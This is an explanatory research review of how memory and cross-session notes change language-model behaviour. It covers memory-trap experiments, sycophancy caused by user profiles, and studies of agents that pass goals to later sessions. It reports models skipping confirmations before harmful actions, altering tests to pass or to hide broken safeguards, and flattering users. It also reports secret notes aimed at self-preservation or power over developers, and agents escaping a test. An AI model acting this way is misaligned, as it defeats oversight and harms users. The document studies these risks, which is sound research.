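ORBIT, LAMER and MAGE deliberately train the model to take later attempts into account, and it can have an instrumental control incentive on what it will read. It learns to accept less reward now for more later, a willingness that *Open Problems with Myopia* associates with deception. Here, the model makes this trade to find out how a game works.

The incentive to improve later attempts ends with the series. All three methods train on series of at most three attempts, a limit Lin and colleagues chose because longer transcripts would not fit in a context of about 32,000 tokens. The program then clears the record and draws another task, so training never credits an action with success on a different task. Discounting also weakens the incentive within the series. Rentschler and Roberts instead gave each attempt a fixed 1/30 chance of being the last, so a series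 averaged 30 attempts and their agent could not predict which one would be final.

A model trained on three attempts might learn to stop exploring at the third, or to explore whenever it expects another attempt. Both habits earn the same reward in training, because training never includes a fourth attempt. Carlsmith thinks, based on reasoning rather than measurement, that training on longer episodes makes models more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, because it encourages them to think further ahead, even though it doesn't directly reward such goals.

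Several experiments have run agents for more attempts than they were trained on, but they measured competence. Duan and colleagues trained their maze agent on two attempts and ran it for five. In the small mazes, it took 42.6 to 43.9 steps on the additional attempts, slightly more than on its second attempt but fewer than on its first. MAGE models trained on three attempts continued to solve more tasks after the third. Shalev and colleagues found that their trained instruction writer kept improving its instructions after the fourth round, the last in its training data. Kim (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, found that models trained on shortened tasks coped better with longer ones. An agent can achieve all of these results by making good use of what is already in its context, without giving up anything for a later attempt.

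No published experiment appears to have tested whether concern for later attempts spreads past the last trained one. Researchers could test this by extending the bandit example. They would take a model trained on three attempts and, on the third, offer it an untried tool that would lower its reward by 0.1 now but raise it by 0.2 on a fourth attempt. They would tell the model in some runs that the third attempt is its last, in others that a fourth will follow, and in the rest that a fourth will follow but the record will be erased first. If the model tried the new tool mainly when a fourth attempt could use the result, its concern would have spread at least that far. Researchers could then replace the fourth attempt with a different task where the same information would help, to test whether the concern also extends across the reset between tasks.

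## How notes from ordinary sessions change later behavior

A model can change its own later behavior without any training that rewards it for doing so. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results. When the model asked for confirmation, the user said there was no need to check, and the model saved a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a new session, the user asked it to apply the month-end payment settings, which would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. In ten runs without the note, the model never applied the settings without further prompting. With the note, it applied them without comment in all ten runs.

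Nobody in this example attacked the system or rewarded it for the mistake. Shao and colleagues likewise saw no harmful choices from agents without memory. However, their refund-giving agent had seen refunds earn good ratings, while the note about confirmation contained no such feedback.

### A harmless session and a task that doesn't fit

Liang and colleagues call this kind of failure a memory trap, and their experiments all have two stages. First, an agent completes a scripted, harmless session that encourages a preference or procedure suited to the task. Then it starts a fresh session on a task where that preference or procedure doesn't fit. Before the second task, the harness loads the full transcript of the first session, a note the same model wrote about it, or no memory at all. The right behavior on the second task is the same under all three conditions, so any difference in behavior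 is an effect of the memory. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

They distinguish between writing too broad a rule and applying a rule too broadly. Let H be the history of the first session and m the memory kept from it. S(H) is the set of situations where the session's lesson is appropriate, and S(m) is the set that the memory's wording covers. In the writing error, S(m) includes situations outside S(H). In the reading error, the agent acts on the memory in a situation outside both sets.

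Suppose that acting without asking is fine in one context, c₀, such as clearing out scratch files, and harmful everywhere else. A note can keep this condition or drop it:

full note = (act without asking, in c₀)

shortened note = (act without asking)

An agent that follows its notes to the letter does no harm with the full note. With the shortened one, it does harm on every task outside c₀, so its rate of harmful actions rises from 0 to

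P(x ≠ c₀)

where x is the context of the later task. If three in ten later tasks lie outside c₀, the rate is 30 percent, even though the remembered action is still right in c₀. An agent that had the full note and still acted without asking outside c₀ would be making the reading error. Any harm from a raw transcript counts as a reading error too, because the transcript records the session itself and can't state too broad a rule.

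### Acting without checking

In the first set of experiments, the agents did 20 small coding chores, such as deleting a to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user answered with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The later tasks were simulated but serious. In 200 of them, inspecting the situation revealed a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In another 100, an optional check would have revealed the problem without the user's help.

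Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1 percent of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it 66 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the kind of task, and Opus 4.7 skipped it 35 to 58 percent of the time. These are the average rates of unsafe action on the 200 tasks that called for asking the user:

| Model | No memory (%) | Transcript (%) | Note (%) |
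|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 80.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 53.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

Even if "you don't need to keep asking me" is a standing permission, it covers questions to the user, not the agent's checks of its own work, and the notes suppressed the optional checks too. In another version, the user said only "you should prioritize speed here". Only 32 of 575 notes limited this request to the task at hand, and with notes like these Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely 51 to 72 percent of the time.

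The writing error was common. A model that compared 599 permission notes with the original instructions rated 93 percent of the notes as broader. But a developer couldn't find all the dangerous notes by reading them, because a note's wording was a poor guide to its effect. Notes with narrower ratings still led to unsafe actions 79 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the broadest. GPT-5.6 stated a standing rule in only 15 percent of its permission notes, compared with 69 to 94 percent for the Claude models, but its notes still raised the rate of unsafe actions in every comparison.

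### Kind notes and strict notes

The second set of experiments began with users who described a painful event and asked for kindness. One had failed an exam, and Opus 4.7 saved a note about responding with warmth when this user was hurting. In a later session, the user asked for comments on a solution to a probability problem that reduced 66/1326 to 12/221 instead of 11/221. Opus 4.7 missed the error with nine of the ten notes it had written after requests for kindness, compared with two of ten runs without memory.

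The average effect on mathematics was much smaller. Across 992 incorrect solutions, Opus 4.7 missed 21.8 percent of the errors with notes, up from 15.6 percent without them, and Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3 percent, up from 22.0. Judgments of poetry shifted more. When the user's poem was the weaker of two, Sonnet 4.6 preferred it 55 percent of the time with notes, compared with 21 percent without.

Notes from users who had been hurt by lax feedback pushed judgments the other way. With these notes, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60 percent of sound arguments, up from about 1 percent. When the user's poem was the stronger one, the model preferred it only 24 percent of the time, down from 55 percent. The test used only 40 sound arguments, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. People who ask for strict feedback probably want it on later work too, so the agent was right to apply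 the note, but it should not have reported flaws that didn't exist.

### Repairing the wrong test

The third set started with the repairs of outdated tests mentioned earlier. In each of ten sessions, the agent found a failing test that no longer matched correct, locked code, so updating the test was the right repair. Its notes often recorded updating the test as a general procedure.

The agent then worked on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29 percent of runs without memory and 74 percent with its notes. The increase was 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5, the strongest of the five models, rose only from 18 to 19 percent. Opus 4.8 had been fairly resistant to the permission notes, so a model's response to one kind of note doesn't predict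 its response to another.

In one run, Sonnet 5 at first obeyed the instruction not to change the tests. After two failed submissions, it cited its notes, dismissed the instruction as boilerplate, and deleted the contradictory line from the test.

Fable 5 may be less resistant than its overall rate suggests. Liang and colleagues counted runs that reached the 300-message limit as not cheating, and memory changed how often runs reached it. Among finished runs, cheating rose with memory from 22 to 34 percent for Fable 5 and from 60 to 95 percent for Opus 4.8, while Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 60 percent. But finished runs are a selected sample, so neither way of counting is clearly better.

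### Notes compared with transcripts

Transcripts usually did less harm than notes in the permission experiments. The main exception was a group of 47 tasks in which the agent carried out a batch of decisions already marked as reviewed, one of which was harmful. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83 percent of the time on these tasks with either kind of memory. Liang and colleagues do not yet know why.

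The gap was widest after the test repairs. The researchers built 50 cases in which the locked code was a broken safeguard and the failing test was correct. In one, a permission check gave an unknown user an administrator's rights. The table shows how often the agent changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault:

| Model | No memory (%) | Transcripts (%) | Notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
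| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 44.7 | 78.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 76.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 41.2 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

A transcript can show why each earlier repair was right, including evidence that someone had changed the code on purpose, while a note may keep only the rule. Losing those reasons would explain the gap, but notes are also shorter and read more like instructions, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

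The exact rates are uncertain because each model had only six notes. Opus 4.8 hid the fault in 8 percent of cases after five sessions of repairs, 41 percent after ten and 18 percent after fifteen. The wording of a few notes apparently affects the rate a good deal.

### How common the trap might be

These experiments can't show how often memory traps occur in ordinary use. The researchers scripted the first sessions, simulated the high-stakes actions, and chose later tasks outside the memory's scope. Their harness also loaded every note automatically, as Claude Code does. A system that searches its notes instead might never retrieve one about deleting files when handling a request about payments.

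Other material in the memory store can also weaken the effect. When the memory file already held about 2,300 characters of unrelated facts about the user, Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions fell from 80 to 53 percent, as fewer of its notes stated a standing rule. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 showed no consistent reduction.

Observing real use over months would help, but the results would be hard to interpret. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a paper on whether routine use alone can make an agent less safe, notes that a trend over time may come from changes in the incoming tasks instead of the growing memory.

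### User profiles and agreement

Research on user profiles is closer to everyday products. Most of it concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when it shouldn't.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students took their everyday questions to a chatbot, and a model then condensed each student's history into a profile. Five models gave advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested no fault on the poster's part 30 percent of the time. Adding a profile raised this rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change it significantly for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

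The full conversations raised the rate by only 12, 2 and 4 points in the three models that profiles affected. As with notes and transcripts, the condensed version had more influence. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain part of the difference. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern. The full conversations raised its rate by 25 points, and even unrelated artificial conversations raised it by 15.

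A larger comparison found a smaller average effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed directly by a message that invited unwarranted agreement. Such agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. That average is close to the effect of the kindness notes on missed mathematical errors. A profile of a different person made little difference. The increase was only 2.4 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated the profile from the message.

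*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that explicit profiles influenced answers more than other kinds of user context. However, only 5.5 percent of the sycophantic cases in its tests were specific to a few profiles. Most questions that caused sycophancy did so with most profiles.

Tests designed to be hard produce much higher figures. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for sycophancy caused by memory, and the median model failed 97 percent of the tests. The researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a test as failed if any of three answers was bad. Such failures are therefore easy to produce in nearly every model, but the result is not evidence that profiles usually cause them.

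### What the writing step adds

In those studies, the researchers chose or generated the profiles. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial memory systems that extract short statements from a conversation. Invented users expressed a misconception, and the researchers counted how often a model abandoned its correct answer for the user's wrong one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7 percent of the time when it read the full conversation and 41.2 percent when it read only the statements extracted by one system, Mem0. On science and medical questions, the rate was 1.1 percent with the full conversation and 3.5 percent with the extracted statements.

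The extraction tended to keep the user's belief and drop the assistant's correction. Summaries that were about as long as the extracted statements but covered both sides of the conversation cut the rate on moral questions from 41.0 to 12.8 percent. Much of the harm therefore came from what the system left out rather than from how much it shortened the conversation.

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents decide what to save. In one case, a user insisted that throwing belongings away was never right, and the agent recorded a preference for cataloging everything. When it was later asked for a decluttering guide for clients, it told them to catalog every item. Across 16 models, answers in a new session relied on the user's claim in 68.1 percent of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6 percent of runs where it hadn't.

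This gap may be larger than the effect of saving, because agents may be more likely to save claims they already accept. A test on one model, MiniMax-M3, partly avoids this problem. In one agent framework, strongly instructing the agent not to save the claim reduced saving from 22.8 to 14.2 percent of runs, and failures from 35.3 to 29.3 percent. Even if saving caused the entire 32.5-point gap, the drop in saving would explain less than 3 points of the 6-point drop in failures, so the instruction probably also changed how the agent treated the claim.

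A note can also exaggerate a remark without having much effect on later answers. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models wrote notes after a chat in which the user made a passing remark, and between 78 and 100 percent of the notes recorded it as a lasting trait. Compared with notes from the same chat without the remark, these notes led to a clear increase in how much important information a later answer left out only for DeepSeek, by 8 points.

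### Influence without an aim

None of these effects requires a model to care what happens in later sessions. The self-written notes are imperfect evidence for this, because the model in the memory-trap experiments was instructed to keep a note that would help the user later. The transcripts are better evidence, because Sonnet 4.6 wrote nothing for a later reader and the experiment gave it no reward for what happened afterward. It did a chore, and the harness kept the transcript. When it read that transcript in a later session, it acted without asking 33 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent.

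Earlier training may have taught the model to follow any preference it finds in its context. That would help explain how the model used the record in the later session, but it would not give the model a reason, in the first session, to influence the later one. In the formal analysis, such a change in behavior is a side effect, unlike the effect of a note written to pass on a goal. A system can therefore change its later behavior without having any aim beyond the current session. A developer who has shown that a model gives no weight to later sessions would still need to test how it behaves with the memories it accumulates.

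## Notes written to pass a goal to a later session

A model could also deliberately write a note to change what later sessions pursue. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system realizes, in some sessions, that it dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Usually it does something small within the session, such as replacing filler text in its work with something more pleasant. Occasionally it writes a prominent note to make later sessions care about the issue too. It does this secretly because it expects the developer to object to the cost. If later sessions came to care enough about the issue, they might try to take power over the developer. Mallen adds that the system's motives could be justified, and calls the risk "currently speculative".

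The argument behind this example is that memory lets a model's conclusions about its goals outlast the session, and that values favoring influence over the future are the most likely to be among the conclusions it passes on. Seth Herd and Mallen made these two points separately in 2025. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 essay series by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, including Herd, combines them.

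### Conclusions about goals

According to Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, most new beliefs only help an agent pursue its existing goals, but a few change what those goals require. For example, a child who learns where meat comes from may become a vegetarian. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. If it stored that conclusion, it would apply the same values very differently in later sessions. Herd thinks it would be hard to prevent this kind of learning without also losing useful kinds.

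An agent may examine its goals because it is good at long tasks. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* (2025), Herd imagines an agent that sorts product reviews to evaluate a product because a user asked it to. To stay on track, it has to keep checking what each step is for. The same habit could lead it to ask why it does what users ask. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay in the 2026 series, adds that an agent may also reflect when its values conflict, when human preferences are unclear, or when its developer invites it to, as Anthropic does in the document that describes Claude's values. With a memory store, the agent can save whatever it concludes.

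Reflection may also leave an agent's goals unchanged. Herd acknowledges that an agent with good values might reaffirm them or see no reason to question them. In *Perspectives on continual learning*, a survey from the same series, eight of nine AI safety researchers expected agents that keep learning while in use to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected reflection to significantly change the goals of the first transformative agents. The survey was small and informal, and Mallen was one of the respondents, so it mainly shows disagreement among people who already take the question seriously.

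A conclusion also has to survive in the memory store. Models that repeatedly rewrote their lessons about puzzles lost the details that made those lessons useful, and a stored value could become vague in the same way. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that something like cultural evolution will explain much of what motivates AI systems, as it does for humans, but only once the systems are coherent and stable enough. It notes that errors in very long contexts now tend to accumulate.

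Herd suggests that an agent with several open-ended goals may realize that they compete for its time, and that a later change could sacrifice the ones it considers most important. It would then have a reason to settle its priorities and write notes to make its later sessions keep to them. In a test conversation, Claude Opus 4.1 raised the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals, which Herd had not suggested. One conversation is weak evidence that a model would act on the idea. Herd thinks that such self-stabilization could be dangerous, or could help if it fixed good goals in place.

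### Which values get written down

Mallen argues that a session that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass on that goal, because later sessions with the same aim could help achieve it, whereas a session that cares only about helping its current user has no reason to make later sessions share that concern. Sessions that seek influence should therefore leave more notes than one would expect from how often they occur.

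Suppose that among 1,000 sessions, one wants long-term influence and ten have an unusually strong wish to please their current user. If the influence-seeking session writes its value down with probability 0.5, and each user-pleasing session does so with probability 0.01, we should expect 0.5 notes from the first group and 0.1 in total from the second, or five times as many notes recording the rarer value.

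Whether a value spreads further depends on the sessions that read the notes. If one later session reads each note, and accepts the influence-seeking value 10 percent of the time and the user-pleasing value 90 percent of the time, the expected numbers of sessions that adopt them are 0.05 and 0.09. The user-pleasing value then spreads more, even though it produces fewer notes. Models also write notes out of habit or because their instructions call for them, as with the notes about not asking for confirmation, so a value can spread even if it gives the model no motive to spread it.

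The 2026 series offers some evidence for Mallen's claim. In known cases where language models tried to influence the training data of other models, they were playing characters that valued their own survival or replication. Some of these characters persuaded users to post text online that would help other people call up the same character. However, the characters that spread are the ones people notice, so these cases can't show how many influence-seeking characters went unnoticed.

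A critic in the online discussion of the Redwood Research essay argues that selection among text memories is milder than selection in training, so if training has not produced a power-seeking model, memory probably won't. The critic expects memory to spread faults that developers have already seen in training, such as careless work and exploiting flawed tests. Memories that spread quickly should also outcompete slower ones, because selecting memories by their effect on six-month projects allows only two rounds of selection a year, while selecting them daily allows 365.

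Mallen replies that a dangerous goal would more likely come from an unusually ambitious task or from reflection than from selection alone. Work done for real users also persists, whereas work done in training is usually erased. If a model is asked to make progress on a research problem, later sessions can continue or undo what it did, so the model would naturally think about them. The critic accepts this point but doubts that any text could turn a model with fixed weights into one that schemes against its developers. The critic thinks even a deliberate search would not have found such a text for the models of 2025.

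These objections weaken the prediction that influence-seeking values will come to dominate a memory store, but not the narrower claim that a model with a long-term goal can have a reason to write that goal down.

### Notes that people can read

The form of the memory affects how worrying this is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023) that agents whose goals are stored in readable text are safer than other advanced systems. Their reason was that people can predict such an agent's actions from its beliefs and desires, much as they predict one another's.

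The 2026 series makes a similar distinction. It calls updates "bounded" if they can't take an agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and "legible" if people can read them. It describes memory that is unbounded, unreadable and shared by many copies of a model as the most worrying kind. On this view, a notes file read by a frozen model is much less worrying, because a person can read it and delete a line that seems wrong.

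Someone can read a note without knowing what it will do. Liang and colleagues found that the wording of permission notes was a poor guide to how much harm they caused. Text is also easy to copy, which the series lists as one reason files could be riskier than changes to the weights.

Persistent memory may also help keep a system's goals in line with what people want. An agent that remembers its past actions can explain them more accurately, provided it is honest. Its notes show what it knows and what it considered worth keeping. Developers might also correct a fault soon after it appears, and the correction would persist in memory just as a bad conclusion would. Some of the survey's respondents suggested storing examples of good and bad behavior that developers could update while the agent is in use.

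### An experiment with planted goals

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested whether a goal can pass from one session to another through memory. They gave a first session a goal that its users had not asked for and would not approve of. The session could not act on the goal, for example because it lacked a tool or a permission, but it could write to memory. A second session then received an ordinary prompt, an unrelated task and the first session's notes, and it was able to act on the goal. A run counted as a success only if the first session wrote down the goal and the second carried it out.

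The study covered 20 scenarios and 11 models. In one version, the first session's prompt stated the goal, such as preventing the model's own replacement. In another, it described only what the agent cared about, such as a belief that its continued operation was essential to its users. The researchers left Claude Fable 5 out of the averages because its provider's safety filters blocked 15 of the scenarios. These are the success rates for the other ten models:

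| | Goal stated (%) | Only values described (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 58 | 18 |
| Goals that are plainly harmful | 48 | 14 |
| Goals that are wrong in context | 68 | 22 |
| Model with the lowest rate | 21 | 4 |
| Model with the highest rate | 85 | 62 |

When the researchers removed the goal and the values from the first prompt, no second session carried out the goal. In one scenario, an agent on a bank's fraud desk could freeze an innocent customer's account. Gemini 3.1 Pro froze the account in seven of eight runs when the first session had either kind of prompt, and in none of eight when it had a neutral prompt.

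Because the experimenters introduced the misalignment themselves, the study shows that memory can carry a goal from one session to another, not that models form such goals. Das and colleagues say their claims are about whether the behavior can occur, not how often it occurs naturally. The rates also come from favorable conditions, since the researchers ran an automated search for a prompt that produced the behavior in each model and scenario, then measured how often the best one worked. Differences between models may partly reflect how well the search went.

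The lower figure, from prompts that described only values, is more informative about time horizons. Some of the prompts that stated a goal also suggested carrying it into later sessions, so a model could write the note just to follow its present instructions. The values-only prompts did not tell the model to pursue the goal or save it, so a model that wrote it down had apparently inferred that a later session could do what it couldn't. Even these prompts could encourage note-taking, since at least one described the agent as someone who keeps notes because similar situations recur.

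The results don't directly test Mallen's claim about influence-seeking values. All the scenarios that the researchers classed as power-seeking belong to the plainly harmful group, which had the lower success rates. This seems to count against the claim, but models trained to be safe may resist any plainly harmful goal, whether or not it involves influence. A direct test would compare goals that are equally harmful but differ in how much they depend on the future.

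It is also unclear whether the second session adopted the value as its own. It may have followed the note just as it would follow a note about a database server. Second sessions attempted the planted action in 72 percent of runs when the opportunity was there, and in 32 percent when it was missing or unsuitable. An agent that had adopted the goal would probably have been better at telling these situations apart. But carrying out a harmful instruction does damage whether or not the model cares about the goal behind it, so the critic's doubt that text can turn a model into a schemer offers limited reassurance.

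In ten further tests, the researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions, which could add to memory but not delete from it, before checking whether the note still worked. Memory grew substantially in eight of the tests, and in five of these the note remained almost as effective as at the start. In another, an intervening session recognized the note as malicious and saved a warning, after which the action stopped. These tests show that a note can stay effective across many sessions, but they don't show later sessions adopting the goal and writing it down again for others, which would have to happen for a value to spread as Mallen describes. Removing the memory tool reduced the transfer of goals, but they could still pass between sessions by other routes.

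### Three sources of an aim

A model may write a note for a later session because training rewarded it for doing so, because its prompt included an instruction to, or because of a goal it has for other reasons. The note may look the same in each case.

Training gives a model this aim when it rewards notes for the results they later produce, as it did for the coding agents that learned to save files for the rest of a task. Training can also produce a model that wants reward for its own sake. Redwood Research considers this plausible because wanting reward is a simple goal that leads to good scores without any longer-term plan. But a model that wants reward only in its current episode has no reason to write notes for sessions outside that episode.

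When a harness asks for a progress log, the aim of the notes comes from instructions, as it did in the experiment by Das and colleagues. The aim can also come less directly, from an assigned task. Das and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and left notes that agents in other runs read and built on. The agents were looking for solutions to their assigned tasks, so the incident shows that they cooperated across runs but doesn't show that they had a separate goal of their own.

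Goals held for other reasons could come from a character the model has learned to play or from its own reflection. The evidence for these is mostly anecdotal. Herd mentions ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and reports speculation that ChatGPT's memory feature contributed. Das and colleagues cite an early version of Claude that left hidden notes for future instances of itself, and OpenAI models that added unauthorized instructions to the summaries they wrote to continue a task in a new context. We can't tell from these reports alone whether the aim came from the prompt, training or somewhere else.

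To find out why a model wrote a particular note, a developer could rerun the session without the instruction, as Das and colleagues did. They could also compare versions of the model trained with and without credit for later sessions. If the model still wrote the note in both tests, and stopped only when notes no longer reached later sessions, the most likely explanation would be that it had a goal of its own.
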